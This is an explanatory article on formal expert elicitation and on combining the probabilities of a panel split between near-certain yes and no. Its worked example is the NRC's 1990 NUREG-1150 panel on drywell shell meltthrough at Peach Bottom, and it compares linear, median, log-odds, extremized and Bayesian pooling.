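# Expert risk estimates from divided panels: methods from nuclear safety and their use on AI risk

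## What expert elicitation is and what a split panel is

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and recording their reasons. Risk analysts use it when they need a probability for an event that is too rare to count, such as a particular kind of reactor accident, or that may lie thousands of years ahead, such as an earthquake under a nuclear waste store. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began using a formal version in its risk studies in the mid-1980s. Researchers have since put similar questions to specialists in artificial intelligence. The difficult case in either field is a panel in which half the members call the event practically certain and the other half call it practically impossible.

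### Why analysts ask for probabilities

Expert opinion is often the only information available about events that are rare or have not yet been observed (Meyer and Booker 1990, *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion*). *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues 1996), the NRC's guidance for a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, lists four conditions that may justify a formal elicitation: analysts cannot reasonably get the data, the uncertainties are large and matter to the decision, more than one model fits the data, or someone has to judge whether a simplifying assumption is cautious enough. For instance, a few boreholes give a few measurements of how easily water passes through a rock layer, but an undiscovered fracture could make all of them misleading, so someone has to judge how far to trust them.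 Kotra and colleagues insist that elicitation is no substitute for data that could be collected, and the NRC's staff had already complained in 1989 that the repository's planners relied too heavily on experts.

Interviewers ask experts for probabilities rather than written opinions mostly because a risk calculation needs numbers as inputs. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, add that these must be subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. Nobody can run a power plant a thousand times and count the accidents. An interviewer can measure a degree of belief by offering a choice between two bets. For example, one bet pays the expert $100 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 50 red and 50 white balls is red. The interviewer changes the mix of balls until the expert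 has no preference between the bets. The share of red balls is then the expert's probability of rain.

Some scientists dislike expert elicitation. The statistician Leonard Savage replied that people who throw out soft information because it is soft are clearing away the sand in order to build on nothing. Winkler and colleagues go further and agree with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that an event has no single true probability, only the probability each person gives it. In practice, this means two experts who know different things can give different probabilities without either having made a mistake, which one can accept without fully agreeing with de Finetti.

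### The usual steps

Kotra and colleagues describe nine steps. The NRC's later staff handbook, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), has ten, including a project plan and a peer review, but the core of the procedure has changed little.

A small team runs the elicitation. It includes generalists, who know what the numbers are for, and "normative experts", who know probability theory and how to interview. The team starts by choosing specialists who are knowledgeable, represent a variety of approaches, and are willing to put their names to their answers and disclose conflicts of interest. Conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field. In the NRC's 1990 reactor study, Winkler and colleagues report, an employee of a pump manufacturer knew things about the pump that no panel member knew. The organisers sensibly had him testify to the panel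 instead of sitting on it.

Next, the team has to word the question precisely. One check is to imagine a clairvoyant who can see the future but cannot ask for clarification. If the clairvoyant could not answer the question as worded, the wording is incomplete. Winkler and colleagues also want questions about things that someone could in principle measure. A computer model of groundwater may contain a single number for "fracture spacing", but real fractures come in all lengths and directions, so an expert who estimates that number is estimating a simplification in the model, not a measurable property of the rock. If a question is too big to answer in one piece, the team breaks it into narrower ones.

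The experts receive the background material, time to study it, and some training, in which they practise stating probabilities and learn about the usual errors. The best known of these is overconfidence. Meyer and Booker report that when experts estimate how much a quantity varies, they typically give between a quarter and a half of the true variation. Interviewers therefore often ask about the extremes first, before the expert has settled on a central value and become reluctant to move away from it.

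The elicitation itself is a private interview with each expert, in which the team records the expert's numbers and the reasons for them. The team then shows each expert what the answers imply and lets the expert revise them. The experts usually also meet to compare evidence and argue, either before the interviews, after them, or both. Finally, the team combines the answers and writes up the results. Kotra and colleagues insist that the write-up include every individual judgement alongside the combined one, so that a reader can trace what each expert contributed.

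### Combining by discussion and combining by formula

Aggregation turns several experts' probabilities into one. It can be *behavioural*, where the experts talk until they reach a joint answer, or *mechanical*, where they answer separately and the analyst applies a formula, most often a plain average.

Discussion works best when experts disagree because of unstated assumptions. But a forceful or senior member may sway the others, so that the "consensus" is really one person's view. Combining the answers with a formula keeps the experts from influencing each other's answers and lets the analyst easily recalculate with different weights, but it cannot reveal that two experts were answering different questions. Kotra and colleagues prefer structured discussion, with a formula for whatever differences remain. They also want the team to tell the experts that consensus is not the goal.

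The choice of aggregation method can greatly affect the result. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated earthquake hazard at reactor sites in the eastern United States from essentially the same data, and their results differed significantly. Reviewers generally attributed the difference to how each study had aggregated its experts' judgements. Discussion can't always replace a formula, because experts whose opinions are far enough apart will never agree on a joint answer. The analyst then has to combine their estimates with a formula, and the combined figure hides more disagreement than it would for a less divided panel.

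### What counts as a split

A split panel is one whose answers cluster near 0 and near 1, with few in between. Statisticians call this distribution bimodal. The two groups need not be the same size. Four against two is also a split, though in a panel that small, telling a small group from a single outlier is a matter of judgement. Other kinds of disagreement can look similar when an analyst summarises them in a single figure, as these invented panels of six show.

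| Pattern | Six answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Split | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Wide even spread | 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One outlier | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Long tail | 0.001, 0.002, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Neither the average nor the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is enough on its own to distinguish all five panels. The first three panels have the same average, and the evenly spread panel has the same standard deviation as the one with an outlier.

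These differences affect what an analyst should do. An outlier is a single expert who disagrees with the majority, and who may know something the others don't or may have misread the question. A telephone call will often settle which. An even spread suggests that the experts weigh mixed evidence differently, and a middle value describes some expert's opinion, which it does not in a split. In a long tail, most answers are small and a few are much larger, so one or two experts largely determine the average. Without the last expert in the table, the average would fall from 0.09 to about 0.03.

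The common term "outlier" is not much help in describing a split panel. Kotra and colleagues define an outlier as an opinion that lies apart from the views, or the average view, of the other experts. If the average is used, all six opinions in the split panel above are outliers, because each is nearly 0.6 from the mean of the other five.

### Two panels with the same average

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation between occasions and remains even when the mechanism is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so evidence could remove it.

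Suppose two panels estimate the probability that a relief valve will stick when the pressure in a pipe rises. The experts on the first panel all say 0.5, because the water carries grit that sometimes blocks the valve. This uncertainty is aleatory, because whether grit is in the way varies by chance from one occasion to the next. On the second panel, three experts say that the metal always seizes at this temperature, and three say that it never does. An analyst who gives the six equal weight also gets 0.5, but this uncertainty is epistemic, because the valve either always sticks at this temperature or never does, and the panel doesn't know which.

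The two panels' answers give the same probability that the valve sticks on a single occasion, but different probabilities over ten occasions. If the first panel is right, and the grit on one occasion has nothing to do with the grit on the next, the valve will stick about five times, and the chance that it sticks every time is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. On the second panel's answers, the chance that it sticks every time is one half. Suppose the engineers install a second valve of the same design, so that the pipe is safe if either opens. On the first panel's answer, the chance of failure drops from 0.5 to 0.25. On the second panel's answers, it stays at 0.5, because whatever seizes one valve will seize the other. A test is far more useful to the divided panel, because one trial at the right temperature would settle the disagreement, whereas one trial with gritty water would not change the probability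 for the next occasion.

Both figures are degrees of belief, as someone who agrees with de Finetti would point out, but the distinction is still useful because the beliefs respond differently to evidence. A bigger problem is that agreement on 0.5 does not by itself show that the process is like a coin toss. Six experts who each could not decide between "always" and "never" would also write down 0.5, and their uncertainty would be as epistemic as that of the divided panel. Readers can distinguish these two kinds of agreement only by checking the experts' recorded reasons.

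### Where a split can come from

The experts may have answered different questions, and this is the first explanation to check. If some take "stick" to mean "fail to open fully" and others take it to mean "fail to open at all", answers of 1 and 0 may both be correct. Meyer and Booker's handbook of the same year, *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, lists questions open to differing interpretations among the common difficulties of elicitation. To fix the problem, the analyst asks each camp to restate the question in its own words, then rewrites it and asks again. Averaging the old answers would be a mistake, since they are not estimates of the same thing.

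Experts may also disagree because they have seen different evidence, since specialists know neighbouring fields less well than their own. Winkler and colleagues mention an ocean chemist on a panel about the solubility of radioactive elements in brine, who knew a lot about solubility but at first knew nothing about the chemistry of the salt repository being studied. The remedy for this kind of split is to share documents, hold a meeting and ask for a second round of answers. If the experts still disagree after all three, missing information was probably not the cause.

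Disagreements over causal models, in which experts explain the same data by different mechanisms, are much harder to resolve. There is some evidence that experts' answers depend on how they approach a problem. Meyer and Booker found that statisticians who used similar rules of thumb and assumptions reached similar solutions. They found the same pattern among nuclear engineers only after merging the engineers' very varied methods into broader groups, which makes the second result less convincing. If each side reasons correctly from its own model, further discussion may clarify the disagreement without reducing it. It helps to find the step at which the models differ and, if possible, an observation about which they make different predictions. If that doesn't settle the matter, Kotra and colleagues recommend that the analyst run the risk calculation separately for each view.

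Experts' numbers can also differ because they apply different standards of proof. Scientists learn to avoid claiming what they cannot demonstrate, and one of them may write 0 for any failure that nobody has shown to be possible. A safety engineer used to assuming the worst may write 1 for any failure that nobody has ruled out. Their actual beliefs might be quite close. Experts therefore need training, and their answers need to be tested against an imagined urn. An expert who means 0 should prefer a bet on drawing the single red ball from an urn of a thousand to a bet on the event. If the expert hesitates, they were using 0 to judge the evidence rather than to give a probability.

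Finally, the organisers may have created the split through their choice of experts. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists selecting experts for diversity of opinion among the principles of the NRC's method. This is sensible because people with the same training tend to make the same assumptions. But an organiser who invites three members of each of two rival schools will get three answers of each kind, whatever the balance in the field. Meyer and Booker conclude that because experts on a panel are not a random sample, their answers support no inference about a wider population. This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's stated aim of representing "the center, body, and range of the technical community's views". A well-chosen panel can show the range, because one competent advocate is enough to establish that a view exists, but counting the panel's answers cannot show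 how many specialists hold that view, let alone how likely it is to be true. Where the ratio matters, the analyst needs a broader survey of the field or some way of testing which experts deserve more weight.

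## The 1990 reactor study in which six experts split between 0 and 1

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), which engineers usually call NUREG-1150, studied five American nuclear power plants. The study took almost five years and cost $17 million. For one of the plants, the NRC asked six specialists whether molten fuel would break through the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Under many of the conditions they considered, some were certain that it would and others were certain that it would not. The NRC averaged their answers, and most of the plant's estimated risk to the public came from accidents whose probability depended on that average.

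### The accident

The plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling water reactor with an early type of containment called the Mark I. The reactor vessel sits inside a chamber called the drywell, which has a concrete floor and a steel shell. The vessel rests on a pedestal, a hollow concrete support with an open doorway in its wall.

The accident begins when the core loses its cooling and melts. The molten material, which engineers call debris, breaks through the bottom of the vessel and lands on the floor inside the pedestal. It can then run out through the doorway and across the drywell floor to the steel shell. If the debris is hot enough, it may melt a hole in the shell. Cooler debris may still weaken the steel so much that the pressure inside the containment tears it open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted either outcome as "drywell shell meltthrough".

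An early breach is especially dangerous because radioactive material has had little time to settle inside the building and people nearby have had little time to leave. According to the panel's answers, if the shell failed at all, it would most likely fail within an hour of the debris leaving the vessel.

### How the NRC questioned its experts

The NRC had published a first draft of the study in February 1987, and its use of experts drew criticism. Readers sent in 55 letters totalling about 800 pages, and three committees reviewed the draft. One of the four main complaints was that the methods for obtaining and using expert judgement were inadequate. Some critics also objected that the probability distributions often put unusually heavy weight on extreme values. The staff replied that the documentation should give the reasons for any such weights. They also adopted a more rigorous procedure,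 which decision analysts, social psychologists and statisticians helped to develop and review.

For the new version, the NRC set up seven panels, each covering one technical area, with members from industry, universities and national laboratories. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, by Breeding, Harper and colleagues, describes a procedure that largely followed the usual steps. The experts also prepared and discussed their own analyses before the elicitation, and afterwards each received a written summary of the elicitation to check.

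The experts could reword, add or drop issues, which should have reduced the number of disagreements caused by vague questions but did not remove them all. The staff later acknowledged that on some issues the experts had understood the question differently and given answers in different formats, so the analysts had to interpolate and extrapolate before averaging the answers.

This procedure was too slow and expensive to use for everything. To estimate how often accidents would damage a core, the analysts took only the most important issues to outside experts and formed a panel from their own staff for the others, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*.

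### Six experts and 48 cases

The panel on Peach Bottom's shell had six experienced accident analysts. Two worked at national laboratories (Sandia and Brookhaven) and two at universities (Wisconsin and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology). The other two came from the engineering company Stone & Webster and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the six experts to assume that debris had already broken out of the vessel, and then varied five conditions that might affect what happened next.

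| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rate at which debris leaves the vessel | Below 50 kg per second, 50 to 100, or above 100 |
| Pressure in the vessel when debris starts to leave | Below 200 pounds per square inch, or about 1,000 |
| Metal in the melt that has not oxidised, as a share of the initial amount | About 35%, or about 65% |
| Superheat (how far the debris is above its melting point) | Below 100 kelvins, or above 100 |
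| Water on the drywell floor | None, or enough to overfill the sumps, with a continuing supply |

With three flow rates and two values for each of the other four conditions, there were 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 cases. For each case, every expert gave a probability of meltthrough as a curve that could rise with the hours since the debris left the vessel. Each curve assumed that its case had occurred and did not include how likely that case was. This design prevented a common kind of disagreement, in which two experts give different answers only because one is picturing a wet floor and the other a dry one.

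The averages ran from 0.33, in cases with water on the floor, to 0.87, in cases with a dry floor and fast, hot, metal-rich debris. Most individual answers were very close to 0 or 1, and in most cases at least one expert was at each end. The averages therefore mostly reflect disagreement among confident experts rather than uncertainty shared by the whole panel.

In case A12, for example, the debris leaves slowly at low pressure, with a lot of unoxidised metal and little superheat, and the floor is dry. Three experts gave a probability of 1 and three gave 0, for an average of 0.5. Case A13 adds water. One of the three who had said 1 changed his answer to 0 because he thought the water would stop the debris before it reached the wall. The other two thought the debris would be largely unaffected and stayed at 1, so the average fell to 0.33.

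One of the six experts believed that flooding the floor would prevent an otherwise certain meltthrough, two believed that the shell would fail with or without water, and three believed that it was safe without water. The average of their estimates implies that flooding reduces the probability of meltthrough by a third, which none of them believed. Flooding might still be worthwhile, but only because the first expert might be right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used these cases to warn readers that the average can be misleading and tends to hide the differences between experts.

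The disagreement also explains why the averages stayed in the middle. If one of six experts says 0 and another says 1, the average must be between 1/6 and 5/6, whatever the other four say. So the fairly narrow range of averages is not good evidence that the physical conditions matter little.

The experts disagreed more in some cases than in others. In case C10, with a dry floor and fast, very hot debris, the six answers averaged 0.87, so none could have been 0 or anything else below about 0.2. In case C12, which differed only in having low superheat, the average was 0.68, and some experts gave intermediate answers. Those who were certain that slow debris would leave the shell intact were evidently less sure about the worst conditions.

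The NRC nevertheless wrote that roughly half the technical community, "as represented by the expert panel", was nearly certain that failure would occur in many core meltdown accidents, and that the other half was equally certain it would not. A panel of six invited people cannot support that claim about the technical community, for the reasons Meyer and Booker gave.

### What the experts disagreed about

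The experts agreed that the shell would fail once the steel reached somewhere between 1,100 and 1,300 kelvins (about 830 to 1,030 °C), and that the composition and temperature of the debris were important. They also seemed to agree that the largest source of uncertainty was the state of the debris and the floor when the vessel failed.

The experts' own answers make it hard to accept that the initial conditions were the main uncertainty. If they were, specifying them should have brought the answers together, but in Case A12, which specified all five, the answers ranged from 0 to 1. Across all 48 cases, changing the conditions moved the average answer by at most 0.54, while replacing one expert with another under the same conditions could change the answer by 1.

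The experts disagreed partly about what limits the spread of debris across a floor. Some thought the limit was hydrodynamic, set by how easily the mixture of molten core and concrete flows, while others thought it was thermodynamic, set by how the mixture gains and loses heat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission believed that this difference had strongly influenced the answers, although its summary does not link either theory to a particular answer.

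The experts disagreed about causal models, and more information about the initial conditions would not have resolved this. Each expert was consistent from case to case, and most held strongly to a single line of reasoning that was often physically incompatible with another expert's. The panel's 288 answers are much weaker evidence than 288 independent answers would be, because most of them follow from about six lines of reasoning.

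The experts probably should not have been so confident. The NRC assumed that debris of a given kind either melts through a given shell or does not, with no element of chance. If so, three of the six were certain of something false in case A12, however the shell would really have behaved. Specialists had also recently done badly on a related problem. In 1987, Sandia tested a scale model of a concrete containment under slowly rising pressure, after organisations in several countries had tried to predict where and at what pressure it would fail. Only one prediction was close. A pressure test on concrete differs from molten debris against steel, but the poor predictions are some reason to distrust answers of exactly 0 or 1.

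### How the average entered the risk model

The NRC needed one input for its risk calculation, which used an event tree, a branching diagram in which each path represents one way an accident could unfold. The branches before the question about the shell determine the flow rate, pressure, metal content, superheat and whether there is water on the floor, so each path that reaches the question matches one of the 48 cases. The analysts used the panel's average for that case, weighting each expert equally.

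The analysts assumed that the shell either would or would not fail under given conditions, so they treated the uncertainty as epistemic. They ran the calculation many times, with different values for the uncertain inputs on each run, and set the branch to 1 on some runs and 0 on the others. For a probability of 0.3, the branch would be 1 on 30% of the runs and 0 on the rest. In case A12, the branch is 1 (the shell fails) on half of the runs and 0 (it holds) on the other half, rather than 0.5 on every run.

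This is a sensible way to treat a fact that nobody knows. Each run assumes that one camp is right, and the spread of the results shows how much the risk depends on which one it is. But six experts who had all said 0.5 would have produced the same proportions of ones and zeros. The final risk estimates therefore reflect the panel's uncertainty about the shell without showing whether the experts disagreed or were all undecided. A reader has to check the individual answers to find that out.

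The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported the following results for accidents that start inside the plant, which excludes earthquakes, for example.

| Type of core damage accident | Accidents per 10 million years of operation | Mean probability of meltthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| Transient (a disturbance that requires a shutdown) | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| Station blackout (loss of alternating-current power) | 20.8 | 0.44 |
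| Transient in which the reactor fails to shut down | 19.3 | 0.42 |

The probability of meltthrough, weighted by how often each type of accident occurs, is about 0.42. This is lower than many of the case averages, presumably because some core damage accidents end before any debris leaves the vessel. The panel's answers apply only after a core has melted, which is rare. Multiplying the probabilities by the accident frequencies gives a little under two meltthroughs per million years of operation.

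The answers did, however, greatly affect the estimated consequences of such an accident. The mean probability of early containment failure, given core damage, was 0.56. It fell to 0.20 when the analysts assumed that meltthrough was impossible, which left causes such as excessive pressure and steam explosions. Accidents involving meltthrough contributed about 70% of the estimated risk of later death from cancer and about 60% of the estimated risk of early death.

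The mean of 0.56 falls between two very different views. On one, the containment would usually survive the early part of a core meltdown, and on the other it would nearly always fail. An expert who always said 0 would have put the probability of early failure at 0.20. If three of the six had done so, the other three experts' answers would have to imply an average of about 0.92 to bring the mean up to 0.56. The actual split was less clean, as case C10 shows, so this description is approximate.

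### The reviewers' objections

In June 1989 the NRC published a second draft, which included the split panel. Three groups reviewed it: a special committee chaired by Herbert Kouts, a committee of the American Nuclear Society, and the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. They generally thought the study was much improved. The Kouts committee welcomed the formal use of experts, saying that safety studies are full of engineering judgement that readers usually can't see.

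The same committee pointed out that the study had given every expert equal weight and had not tried methods that weight experts unequally. The NRC's staff replied that they had considered several methods and had chosen equal weights because many studies had found that this simple method performed best. This is a reasonable defence of equal weights as a general policy, but it is less convincing for case A12. The average there is just the share of the total weight that belongs to the experts who said 1, and the method's good record on other questions does not show that this share should be one half.

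More damagingly, the committee also observed that the combined probability of meltthrough "depends critically on the composition of the expert panel". For example, if the NRC had replaced one of the experts who said 0 in case A12 with someone who said 1, the average would have risen from 0.50 to 0.67.

The experts' estimates had already changed between the two drafts. In a letter of 15 November 1990, the Advisory Committee noted that the experts for the first draft had predicted a high probability of early failure for the Mark I containment, while a different group split on the question for the second draft. The Committee thought that knowledge of the physics had not changed in any major way. The staff answered that more information had become available on a number of important issues, but their example was direct containment heating, a different way for a containment to fail. This does not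 explain why the estimate for the Mark I had changed, and the change of experts remains the more likely reason.

The Advisory Committee also disliked how the NRC had chosen its experts. It had the impression that the organisers wanted a wide range of views, and it would have preferred people selected primarily for their understanding of the phenomena. The organisers defended their choice by arguing that a narrower panel would have understated the uncertainty. This is a good argument if the purpose is to show the range of opinion, but the NRC then averaged the answers, so the result depended on how many experts were in each camp.

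The Advisory Committee also complained about how the experts were funded. It had heard that the study paid for only about 20% of them, and that the rest came from the NRC or from organisations with NRC contracts. The staff replied that the study supported about 30% of the experts, other NRC projects 45%, and the nuclear industry 25%. The NRC was therefore still paying for about three quarters of the experts, so the correction does little to answer the concern about dependence on the NRC. Neither side gave any evidence that funding had affected the answers about the shell.

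Averaging caused trouble on other panels too. Three experts considered whether high temperatures would break a pipe called the hot leg, and the Kouts committee could find only one probability distribution among their answers. The other two experts had given rules, such as that the pipe would always fail if it stayed hot for long enough, and the committee could not see how the analysts had averaged these with the distribution. The staff replied that all three experts had dealt with the temperature of the pipe. They added that, on some issues, one expert might attribute the uncertainty to chance and another to ignorance, and that their method could accommodate both. But a number produced from both would mix uncertainty due to chance (aleatory) with uncertainty due to ignorance (epistemic).

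Another panel, on leaks from the seals of coolant pumps, also produced a bimodal distribution. The Kouts committee said an experiment could settle the matter. The staff replied that they had asked experts in order to characterise current understanding, not to resolve the issue. This is probably the best defence of the meltthrough panel as well. Current understanding was divided, and the study published each expert's curves for four of the cases so that readers could see this. But this defends only the individual answers. The Advisory Committee argued that "with insufficient information there can be no experts", and so doubted whether even those answers counted as expert opinion.

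None of the reviewers wanted the NRC to delay the study for further analysis. According to Taylor (1991), *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, the draft final version had already gone to the commissioners on 7 November 1990, eight days before the Advisory Committee wrote its letter. The averages stayed in the study, but the staff agreed that meltthrough needed a better answer than a poll of six people could give. The NRC continued to fund research on it, and researchers later divided the physics into separate questions.

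## What the common aggregation formulas do with a split panel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's equal-weight average is one of several formulas that turn a panel's answers into a single number. The formulas usually give similar results when the experts roughly agree, but on a split panel the results can differ more than tenfold. Suppose six experts estimate the probability that a steel shell will fail. Three of them (the high camp) say 0.99, and the other three (the low camp) say 0.01.

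### The linear pool and the median

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. If n experts give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the analyst gives them weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the result is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, the linear pool gives (3 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01)/6 = 0.50. The result barely changes if the high camp says 0.999 instead (0.505) or if the low camp says 0.0001 (0.495). But it drops to 0.34 if one expert moves from the high camp to the low camp. When the answers are exactly 1 and 0, the same switch lowers it from 0.50 to 0.33, as it did in the reactor study. On a split panel, a linear pool mostly reflects how many experts are in each camp, which is why the reactor study's result depended so heavily on who was on the panel.

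Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish between representing the experts' opinions fairly and making the best use of their evidence. They argue that the linear pool can be defended for the first purpose but not the second. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, similarly say that a combined distribution can ideally serve as a summary of current expert opinion. But 0.50 is a poor summary of this panel, since none of the six experts believes it. It is the right probability for someone who thinks that exactly one camp is right and that each is equally likely to be, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

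The median is the middle answer or, in a panel with an even number of members, the midpoint of the two middle answers. Here the two middle answers come from opposite camps, so the median is also 0.50. The median protects well against a single outlier, but on a split panel it amounts to a majority vote. A seventh expert would move it to 0.01 or 0.99, depending on which camp they joined, or to 0 or 1 if the camps' answers were exactly 0 and 1.

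### The log-odds average

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. To find the log-odds average, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, and statisticians often call it logarithmic or geometric pooling. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the analyst raises each expert's probability for an outcome to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

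On the original panel, the high camp's log-odds are ln 99 = 4.60 and the low camp's are −4.60. They average 0, which is a probability of 0.50. If the high camp says 0.999, its log-odds rise to 6.91, the average is 1.16, and the pooled probability is 0.76. If the low camp instead says 0.0001, its log-odds fall to −9.21, the average is −2.31, and the pooled probability is 0.09.

This sensitivity to small probabilities is useful when experts have ruled out different things. Suppose one of three pipes is leaking. One expert gives pipe A a probability of 0.01 and the other two pipes 0.495 each. Another gives pipe B 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. If both experts have good reasons, the leak is probably in pipe C. The linear pool gives pipe C 0.495, no more than each expert did, while the logarithmic pool gives it 0.78. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses an example of this kind to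 argue for logarithmic pooling. But a shell either fails or survives. If one camp has practically ruled out failure and the other has practically ruled out survival, no third outcome remains, and the result depends on which camp used the more extreme number.

Experts can hardly distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, a factor of ten in the probability that the shell survives. Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, compared 529 expert estimates of probabilities and frequencies with the correct values. About 20% of the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, as were nearly 60% of those for events with a true probability of around 1 in 100,000. The estimates covered only nine subject areas, and the comparison measures how often experts are wrong, not whether they can tell two small probabilities apart. Still, a formula is hard to trust when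 such a common error moves its result from 0.50 to 0.76.

A single expert can also have a large effect. If one member of the low camp writes one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the log-odds average falls from 0.50 to 0.18, the same drop as if a member of the high camp had switched to the low camp's estimate.

When some experts say exactly 0 and others exactly 1, as in case A12 of the reactor study, the log-odds average is undefined, because their log-odds are minus infinity and plus infinity. (Dempster's rule, which combines degrees of support instead of probabilities, fails on such a panel for much the same reason.) Dietrich and List therefore restrict the formula to experts who give every possibility some positive probability. An analyst could replace each 0 and 1 with a slightly less extreme value, but the choice of value can determine the result. Suppose four experts say 0 and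 two say 1. Replacing these with 0.01 and 0.99 gives a combined probability of 0.18, using 0.0001 and 0.9999 gives 0.04, and using 0.000001 and 0.999999 gives 0.01.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* defends the log-odds average by citing a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues for the claim that this average typically does better than the linear pool on real data. It also reports that the linear pool often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data too closely. Neither claim is specific to panels split between 0 and 1.

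### Extremizing

Some analysts "extremize" the combined probability, which means pushing it further from 0.5, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. There is good reason to do this when experts have separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each raise their probability for an event from a much lower starting point to 0.9 because of evidence the others haven't seen. The group has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be higher than 0.9.

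*Aggregating forecasts*, an online review of these methods, describes a study that used data to estimate which value of a gives the lowest Brier score (the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0). The estimates ran from 1.161 to 3.921. On the original panel, the choice of a makes no difference, because the average log-odds are 0 and multiplying by a leaves them at 0. But if the high camp says 0.999, the result could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.99, depending on a.

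The table compares the rules, with equal weights and a = 2 for extremizing.

| High camp | Low camp | Linear pool | Median | Log-odds average | Extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three say 0.99 | Three say 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three say 0.999 | Three say 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Three say 0.99 | Three say 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Two say 0.99 | Four say 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
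| Three say 1 | Three say 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Two say 1 | Four say 0 | 0.33 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

Extremizing is hard to justify on most split panels. The argument for it assumes that the experts have different evidence pointing the same way. Members of a split panel have often read and discussed the same documents, and they disagree about what the documents mean.

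### Treating the answers as evidence

A Bayesian analyst treats the experts' answers as data, much like readings from six instruments. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, gives the general formula, in which the analyst's final probability is proportional to the prior (what the analyst believed before hearing the experts) multiplied by the likelihood of hearing those answers. For a yes-or-no question it is easiest to use odds:

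final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing these answers if the shell will fail, divided by the probability of hearing them if it will hold.

Suppose the analyst thinks an expert is ten times more likely to say 0.99 if the shell will fail than if it will hold, and ten times more likely to say 0.01 if it will hold. If the experts' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole panel is 10³ × (1/10)³ = 1, so an analyst who began at 0.1 stays at 0.1. The same is true if ten is replaced by a thousand, as long as the two camps are equally credible. This is awkward for an organisation that consulted experts because it had no good estimate of its own, but the panel has given it no reason to move in either direction, which the linear pool's 0.50 doesn't show.

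Even if the experts are equally credible, answers of 0.01 and 0.99 may not reflect equally strong evidence. Suppose that all six experts started from a shared prior of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and then each saw some private evidence. For an expert who ends at 0.99, the evidence multiplied the odds by 891, from 1/9 to 99. For an expert who ends at 0.01, it only divided them by 11, from 1/9 to 1/99, so the high camp must have seen far stronger evidence.

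Dietrich and List show how to combine such answers by multiplicative pooling, in which the analyst multiplies the prior odds by the factor by which each expert's evidence changed them. They prove that only multiplicative pools give the same result whether one expert learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. On this panel, the final odds are 1/9 × (891/11)³ = 59,049, or a probability of 0.99998, so the three experts who thought failure almost impossible have had practically no effect. This is correct if six people independently found evidence of exactly the strength their answers imply, which no sensible analyst would believe.

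### Experts who share a model

If three experts use the same wrong model of how molten debris spreads, all three will be wrong together. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that estimates with correlated errors are worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional estimate can fall very quickly.

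In the simplest case, the errors follow a normal distribution, they are equally large, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Then n experts are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.9, three experts are worth 1.07, and a hundred experts are worth only 1.11. However many members of a school the organisers invite, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent experts.

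In the example with the shared prior of 0.1, counting each camp as one source gives final odds of 1/9 × 891/11 = 9, which is a probability of 0.90. The estimated chance that the shell survives rises from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 10, although no expert has changed their answer.

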